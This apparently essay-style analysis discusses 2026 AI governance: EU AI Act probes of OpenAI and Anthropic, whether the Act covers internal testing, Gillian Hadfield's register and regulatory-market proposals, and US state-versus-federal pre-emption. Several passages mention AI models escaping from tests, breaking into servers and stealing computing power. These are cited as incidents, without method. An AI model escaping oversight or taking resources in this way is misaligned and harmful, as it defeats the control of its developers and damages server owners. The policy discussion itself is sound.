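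Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. American officials are also investigating, under older law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents in October, and that a non-profit group has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law.

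In September, OpenAI announced a new internal system for reporting incidents faster. The timing suggests that outside pressure helped, but the pressure came from employees, journalists and security researchers as well as the Commission. Nobody has yet shown that a disclosure law has prevented an incident.

Several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, warn in an open letter that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop its own ability to verify claims about computing power and test results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises the letter, also reports criticism of how slowly the Commission enforces the Act and how few resources it devotes to it.

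### Does the EU law cover internal testing?

The break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) therefore asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The lawyer Barry Scannell said it clearly does not, and that its drafters "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission will not police testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

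The comparison is persuasive as policy, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the agent's model was on sale. But the exemption depends on when the developer puts the model on the market, not on where the damage occurs, so the official's interpretation needs support from elsewhere in the Act.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to apply the duty to the development of any model the company later sells. A model that never leaves the company would then remain exempt, even if it were the most dangerous one. The case for exemption would also be weaker if an escaped agent had been running on a model already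 on sale.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Other texts address the problem more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. The Council of Europe convention exempts research only if the testing could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU could adopt a similar exception. Until it does, a court may have to decide whether the Act applies at the stage when companies know least about what a new model will do.

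### Hadfield's case for registers

Hadfield argues that most debates about AI law start with the wrong question. Governments ask which rules they want, but they also need institutions that make it possible to write and enforce those rules. Courts can hold a company to a contract because a public register shows that the company exists and where to deliver legal papers. States register cars, pesticides and doctors, but the United States has no register designed specifically for AI.

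She proposes a registration scheme for frontier models. Before offering such a model in a country, its developer would confidentially tell the government the model's size, what data it was trained on, how the developer tested it and what risks the developer found. The model would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers check that a new worker may legally work. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

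A second register would identify AI agents. If an agent orders $50,000 of goods and never pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue, but the agent may have acted for days without identifying its owner. Under Hadfield's proposal, every agent would have a durable public identity linked to a responsible person or company. The law might eventually allow agents to own property and be sued themselves, which would also require registration. A government could revoke a dangerous agent's registration so that law-abiding businesses would refuse to deal with it.

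The third proposal, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would set a required outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would license competing private regulators to turn this outcome into tests, and every developer would have to choose a regulator. This would let the government decide how much risk is acceptable without designing the tests itself. California may be moving in this direction. Mills reports that the state enacted SB 813 in 2026, and the bill's original version would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models.

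Developers could choose the most lenient private regulator, just as banks once looked for generous credit ratings. Hadfield would have the government withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcome. This would work for frequent harms such as car accidents, but for rare disasters the results would arrive too late. A regulator whose clients had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year would still have a 60 percent chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would have to examine the tests themselves, which would require the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

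Registers are attractive mainly because legislators can agree on them while still disagreeing about the danger. But registers are not neutral in practice. China already registers algorithms and chatbots, and uses the system partly to control political speech. Hadfield's model register would also begin only when a developer seeks to deploy a model, so it might not have included a model that escaped during earlier tests. Nor would an expired registration stop an agent that steals computing power. Registration works best on companies and agents that need honest customers. For frontier models, it would have to start before the first dangerous test.

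### Who sets the anchor in the United States?

The US Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the states have set the priorities. Hadfield counts more than 1,000 state AI bills by mid-2025, though most bills never become law. After the Senate dropped the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump tried to limit them by executive order in December 2025. Besides instructing the FTC, the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws, and requested a proposal for a national law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption), but an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so this strategy depends on courts and Congress.

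Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules for a product they sell everywhere. They add that a large state such as California can in effect set policy for the whole country, although other Americans did not elect its legislature. Opponents reply that federal inaction would leave people with no protection, and that states can try different approaches and learn from one another. The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier models than for other AI, because New York copied much of California's law, SB 53. That law also allows California to accept reports under an equivalent federal system instead of its own.

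The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI rules is also about which harms the law should protect people from. A federal law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would leave AI regulated only by markets and older laws. If it replaced them all with a duty to disclose catastrophic risks, job applicants in Colorado would lose their new right to a human review. If it set only a minimum standard, states could add to it, and companies would still face some of the differences between state rules that they complain about.

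Congress could also limit a national standard, with federal inspectors, to harms that cross state lines, such as damage by an escaped frontier model. Colorado can protect its own job applicants whatever other states do, so the main argument for overriding its law is that companies would save money.

Frontier models create the same problem between countries, and a US federal standard would not solve it. The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make a global agreement easier. Uuk also reports that Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", so American support for such a body may have to begin in Congress.
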